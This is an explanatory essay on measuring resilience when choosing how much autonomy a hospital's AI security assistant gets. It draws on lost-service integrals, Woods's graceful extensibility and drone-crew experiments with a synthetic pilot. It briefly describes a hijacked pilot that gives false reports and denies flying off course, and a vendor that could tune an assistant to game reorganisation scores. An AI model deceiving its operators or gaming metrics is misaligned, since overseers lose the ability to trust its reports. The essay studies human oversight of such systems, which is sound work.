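In 2003 the engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a simple measure of recovery for communities hit by earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a service over time and took the area between the normal line and the actual one as the loss:

lost service = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt

Q(t) is the share of normal service available at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the disruption to full recovery. A hospital that works at half its normal capacity for four hours loses 0.5 × 4 = 2 service-hours.

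This example, again with invented numbers, uses the measure to compare two policies over a month with one attack. If the assistant asks first, the intruder gets further, and the hospital loses 60% of its service for five hours, or 3.0 service-hours. If the assistant acts alone, the hospital loses 20% for two hours, or 0.4 service-hours. But acting alone also causes false isolations, each of which loses the hospital 0.1 service-hours, for example 5% of service for two hours.

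| False isolations in the month | Lost service if the assistant asks first | Lost service if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 26 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The table assumes that the analyst rejects every wrong isolation. If she approves one in ten, as in the threshold calculation, asking first also loses a little service on false alarms, and acting alone ties with it at about 29 false alarms instead of 26. Halving the time staff take to reverse each false isolation has a larger effect, moving the tie from 26 to 52.

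Acting alone and asking first lose the same number of service-hours when there are 26 false isolations per attack, so which one loses less depends on how often attacks happen. With ten false isolations a month and one attack a year, acting alone loses 12.4 service-hours over the year and asking first loses 3.0.

A hospital that judges the policies by its monthly figures could easily choose the wrong one. With one false isolation a month and one attack a year, for example, acting alone loses 1.6 service-hours over the year, about half as much as asking first. But asking first looks better in each of the 11 months without an attack, because it loses nothing while acting alone loses 0.1 service-hours.

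### Where lost service misleads

Losing all service for three hours and losing 5% for 60 hours both count as 3.0 lost service-hours, but the full outage could kill a patient, while the ward might hardly notice the partial one. A hospital can therefore also set a minimum level of service, such as a rule that no ward may be without its medication charts for more than 15 minutes.

Measuring how long a system takes to recover separately from how well it recovers also helps. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned experiment in which a drone pilot has to respond to a cyber attack. For some responses, a monitoring program would predict how many minutes recovery should take and what percentage of the drone's functions would return, with a margin of error for each.

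The hospital's technician might face a similar choice between opening a read-only copy of the records, which brings back 70% of the ward's service in ten minutes, and restoring the server, which brings back all of it in an hour. If the ward has no service during that hour, restoring the server loses 1.0 service-hour. Opening the copy first loses less only if somebody restores full service within about three hours. At 02:10, with one technician and no relief until morning, restoring the server might be better, unless a patient needs a drug in the next hour.

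The measure suits ransomware much better than theft, because theft doesn't have to reduce service. If an intruder uses a stolen account to copy every patient record, no service is lost. An assistant that disables the account may interrupt somebody's work, and so get a worse score than one that did nothing.

### Graceful extensibility

Lost service measures how well a hospital came through past disruptions. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes several meanings of resilience, including the ability to rebound and robustness, which means absorbing a wider range of disruptions. Lost service reflects both, because a robust hospital loses less service and one that rebounds quickly loses it for less time. Woods is more interested in what happens at the edge of the range a system can handle, where a brittle system collapses. Graceful extensibility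 is the ability to stretch when demands exceed what anyone planned for.

The hospital's play for the file server covers one server on a night when the analyst may be slow to answer. Suppose instead that an attack disables the file server, the telephones and the electronic door locks together while the analyst is in an ambulance with appendicitis. None of the hospital's plays covers this. In a brittle hospital, the assistant blocks what it is allowed to block, reaches its cap and keeps trying to call the analyst even though the telephones are down. In a more adaptable hospital, the senior nurse already has authority to approve an isolation, a neighbouring hospital's analyst has a working login, and the porter has a key to the pharmacy.

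Nobody could arrange those things at 02:10. Woods (2018) argues that the ability to see that a plan no longer fits, and to change it, has to exist before the event. This ability can grow or degrade over time. He also counts following the plan as adaptation, as long as people keep checking whether it still suits the situation. Carrying out a play correctly therefore doesn't by itself make an assistant brittle. The assistant becomes brittle if neither it nor anyone else can tell when the play no longer makes sense.

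More autonomy can reduce lost service while also reducing the ability to stretch. If the assistant contains every ordinary attack, the monthly figures improve, but the analyst practises less and the hospital may decide that it no longer needs a second analyst. The hospital would not see this weakness in its lost-service figures until the assistant failed to contain an attack.

### Spare capacity and early warning

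A hospital can examine what its response to a future attack would depend on, even though it can't observe the response itself. Woods (2019) says that responding to surprise requires investment beforehand. He calls the point at which a person or system can't take on further demands "saturation", and the capacity that remains before that point "capacity for manoeuvre". In his 2025 slides, he applies the idea to AI agents and wants every agent, human or software, to adapt before it gets close to saturation.

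Spare capacity is the easiest part of resilience to measure. In the earlier queue, the analyst has half her time free at three requests an hour but only 8% at 5.5. The assistant also has spare capacity, such as the isolations left under its hourly cap, as does a ward that can work from printed charts for six hours. All of this looks like waste in a quiet month, so it is an obvious place to save money.

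An early warning of overload is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose requests jump to 12 an hour while the analyst can clear six, so the queue grows by one every ten minutes on average. She starts with an empty queue and loses track of events once six requests are waiting, an hour into the surge. A colleague needs 40 minutes to get up and log in. If the assistant calls him when two requests are waiting, he starts work just in time. If it calls him when four are waiting, he starts 20 minutes too late, with eight in the queue. A drill could measure how long after the warning the analyst loses track of events.

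The hospital could also measure how long people and software take to change who does what after a surprise. A series of experiments with drone crews measured this in detail.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Jamie Gorman and colleagues put people in crews of three to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls height and speed, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate by text chat, and each has information that the others need.

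*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises an experiment with 30 drone crews. Ten crews had a software agent as pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had a trained experimenter who asked for information and passed it on at the right moments. The crews with the experimenter did best. The software agent could fly the drone but didn't anticipate what its crewmates needed to know, so its crews spent more effort asking for information than offering it.

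The researchers also measured how regularly each crew's pattern of messages repeated, from 0% (never) to 100% (perfectly). Crews with the software agent were rigid, crews with an ordinary participant were erratic, and the experimenter's crews fell in between, a condition the researchers call metastable. In one example crew of each kind, the figures were 52% for the software agent, 47% for the experimenter and 34% for the ordinary participant. A hospital would struggle to aim for the middle range because it is narrow, and 47% would be hard to tell from 52% on a real night.

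*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) analysed two later experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced problems. The navigator and photographer believed their pilot was an autonomous agent, but an experimenter in another room played the part, so the researchers could make the "agent" fail at chosen moments.

| What failed | Example | How the crew could overcome it |
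|---|---|---|
| Automation | The pilot's display of height and speed went blank | Crewmates sent the missing figures by chat |
| The synthetic pilot | It flew on before the photographer had a good picture | Somebody told it to go back |
| Security (a simulated cyber attack) | The hijacked pilot gave false information and flew towards an enemy area | Somebody reported to an intelligence officer that the drone was off course |

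In the first of these experiments, 22 crews flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, and the attack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission. In the second, 30 crews flew five missions in one session and also faced harder problems, such as a display failure combined with a pilot failure, screens that shut down one after another, and a broken chat link from the photographer to the pilot.

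In a 2019 talk, *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?*, Cooke reported that the 22 crews overcame 65% of the automation failures, 64% of the synthetic pilot's failures and 41% of the attacks (about nine crews). Over the missions, they got better at dealing with failed displays and worse at dealing with the synthetic pilot's failures. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, left the attack out of its analysis because each crew faced it only once.

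The attack is the part most relevant to the hospital because the intruder controlled the teammate itself. The pilot flew towards a known threat and denied doing so, so a crew that relied on the pilot's messages had no reason to worry. An analyst with a compromised assistant would be in the same position.

### How the researchers measured reorganisation

Every second, software recorded the state of the whole system, including who was sending messages, which controls people were using and what the drone was doing. Grimm and colleagues then calculated the entropy of these states over a moving two-minute window:

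entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the window that the system spent in a given state, and the sum covers all the states that occurred. If the system stays in one state for the full two minutes, the entropy is 0. The entropy is 2 if the system divides its time equally among four states, and 3 if it does so among eight. High entropy means the crew and the drone went through many different arrangements in a short time.

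For each failure, the researchers measured the time until entropy first became unusually high, until it peaked, and until it was last unusually high. They treated these as the times the crew took to begin responding, to adapt, and to recover.

They also measured recovery in the crew's actual work. Each target had an efficiency score of up to 1,000, which fell the longer the crew took to get a good picture. The recovery score was the efficiency score on the next target minus the score on the target where the failure happened. That difference is hard to interpret, as two crews from the simulated attack show.

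| | Efficiency during the attack | Efficiency on the next target | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crew | 974 | 980 | 6 |
| Another crew | 458 | 853 | 395 |

The crew with the far lower recovery score did better throughout. The attack barely affected it, so it had almost nothing to recover from. A crew that did badly on both targets would also score close to zero. Grimm and colleagues therefore sorted crews by their usual pattern and counted 29 that did well on both targets, nine that did badly and then recovered, and 19 that did badly on both. These counts add up to 57, but only 52 crews took part, so they are a rough guide at best.

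### What the successful crews did

Entropy rose during failures in both experiments, showing that crews reorganised, but it rose about as much in the weakest crews as in the strongest. The speed of reorganisation was a better sign of how well a crew performed. In the first experiment, when the synthetic pilot failed, crews in which the drone's behaviour took longer to reorganise were less efficient, with a correlation of about −0.33. During the attack in the second experiment, crews that took longer to reach peak reorganisation tended to score lower on the whole mission, with a correlation of −0.53. That corresponds to about 28% of the variation in the score, which is a lot for one number taken from a machine log, but most of the difference between crews remains unexplained.

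The evidence for speed is also less tidy than those two figures suggest, so a hospital can't assume that faster is always better. Grimm and colleagues tested 192 correlations in the first experiment and found 32 that were significant, when chance alone would produce about ten. But many of the 32 overlap because the three times tend to rise and fall together, and some pointed the other way, with slower crews doing better. In Cooke's results, effective crews reorganised the controls and the drone quickly when the pilot failed, but their communication took longer to reach its peak of reorganisation when a display failed. This may be because replacing a blank display requires several minutes of steady messages, so an early burst of activity achieves little.

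How much a crew communicates also seems to matter. Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe one successful crew whose members wrote to each other more during every failure and overcame them all, including the attack. In an unsuccessful crew, the navigator took no part while the pilot was failing, and the photographer did not deal with the attack. Two crews are too few to show that communication made the difference, though the pattern makes sense when each person holds part of the information needed.

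The six best and six worst crews both reported a higher workload than the average ones. So if the hospital chose the level of autonomy that made its analyst's night easiest, she might be less involved when something went wrong. All the crews lost trust in the synthetic pilot over time, and the worst crews trusted it least.

The second experiment compared three kinds of training, with mixed results. Ten crews practised sharing information promptly, ten learned that the pilot was imperfect and that they would need to be persistent, and ten had the standard training. The researchers expected the first kind to help when displays failed and the second to help when the pilot was failing, but the links between speed and performance did not follow that pattern.

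### Using the measures to set a level of autonomy

None of these experiments varied how much authority the pilot had, so they can't show whether a crew would have been more resilient if the pilot had asked before changing course. The participants were young adults recruited around a university, and the experimenter imitated an agent with a very limited vocabulary. The experiments suggest what to measure, but the hospital would have to take its own measurements at several levels of autonomy. The National Academies judged in 2022 that efforts to measure the resilience of human–AI teams were still at an early stage. Researchers often instead measured out-of-the-loop recovery time, which is how long a person needs to regain control after the automation fails.

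Serious attacks are too rare for a hospital to learn enough from its own, but exercises can provide more practice, as long as they include nights when nothing is wrong. An exercise made up only of detected attacks would favour an assistant that acts alone, just as a simulator without harmless anomalies does. Kim and colleagues planned 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert, so the pilot would face false alarms and undetected attacks as well as real alerts. Their 2018 presentation reports no results, but it builds on an earlier finding that operators without special preparation respond late to cyber attacks or can't reliably choose a suitable response.

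The result still depends on the mix of scenarios. Under the invented policies from the start of this section, an exercise with one attack and one false alarm loses 3.0 service-hours if the assistant asks first and 0.5 if it acts alone. With one attack and 30 false alarms, asking first loses fewer hours. As in the joint test, the hospital therefore has to weight each type of scenario by its expected frequency. It can estimate that frequency from its own alerts for false alarms, but not for attacks.

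Using the same scenarios at every level removes another source of error. Suppose a hospital loses 1.0 service-hour in a mild attack if the assistant asks first and 0.6 if it acts alone. In a severe attack, it loses 8.0 if the assistant asks first and 7.2 if it acts alone. Acting alone is better in both cases. But if the team whose assistant asks first gets the mild attack and the other team gets the severe one, the hospital will compare 1.0 with 7.2 and wrongly conclude that asking first is better.

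This works for recovery but less well for surprise, because each surprise needs a new analyst at each level and most hospitals have only a few analysts. The designers also have to invent the surprises, and the National Academies note that the events that defeat a system often come from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate.

Adaptation is also hard to score when it does happen. In the drone experiments, the researchers knew exactly when each failure began and whether the crew got its picture. Cooke lists cyber defence among the fields that often lack such ground truth outside the laboratory. The hospital may learn only weeks later, if at all, when an intrusion started. Entropy would be a poor substitute because it rises both when people are confused and when they are coping. A checklist might be no better. If a nurse reads patients' allergies to the pharmacy over her own phone,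 an observer using the checklist would record a breach of procedure, though she may have prevented a death. It would be more useful to record facts such as who noticed that the plan no longer fitted, when somebody changed it and what care the patients received in the meantime.

These measures are too rough to make good targets. If the hospital rewarded fast reorganisation, staff could raise the score by changing roles at every alarm, and a vendor could tune the assistant to hand tasks back and forth. The measures are safer as a minimum standard. The hospital can reject any level of autonomy that fails the standard, then choose the remaining level that loses the least service.

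Suppose a hospital ward can manage for 45 minutes (an invented figure) without its records. At each level of autonomy, the hospital runs the same number of surprise drills, with the assistant either offline or confidently wrong, and notes the slowest recovery.

| Level of autonomy | Lost service in a month | Slowest recovery in the drills | Within 45 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, asks first | 3.0 service-hours | 25 minutes | Yes |
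| 6, four-minute veto window | 1.9 service-hours | 40 minutes | Yes |
| 7, acts and then informs | 1.4 service-hours | 110 minutes | No |

The hospital would choose level 6, accepting that it would lose half a service-hour more each month than at level 7, so that it can cope when the assistant fails. It could also try to make level 7 acceptable, perhaps by having the analyst work one shift a month without the assistant, and then run new drills. The 45-minute limit is based on what the ward can tolerate, which its nurses know better than any vendor. After only a few drills, 110 minutes is a clear failure, but 40 minutes is too close to the limit to count as a safe pass, and one more bad night could move the hospital back to level 5.
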